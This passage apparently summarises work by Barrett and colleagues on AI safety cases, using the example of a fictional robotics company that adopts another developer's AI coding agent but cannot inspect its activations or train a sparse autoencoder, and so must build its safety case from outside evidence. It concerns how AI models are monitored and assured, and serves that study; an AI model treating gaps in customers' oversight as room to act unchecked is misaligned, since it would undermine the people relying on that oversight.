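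Barrett and colleagues worked through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent from another developer. The company can't inspect the model's activations or train an SAE on them, so it would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could build into its own. They report that frontier developers don't make these available. Until they do, a customer has no certified reading to rely on and has to base its safety case on evidence it can gather from outside the model.
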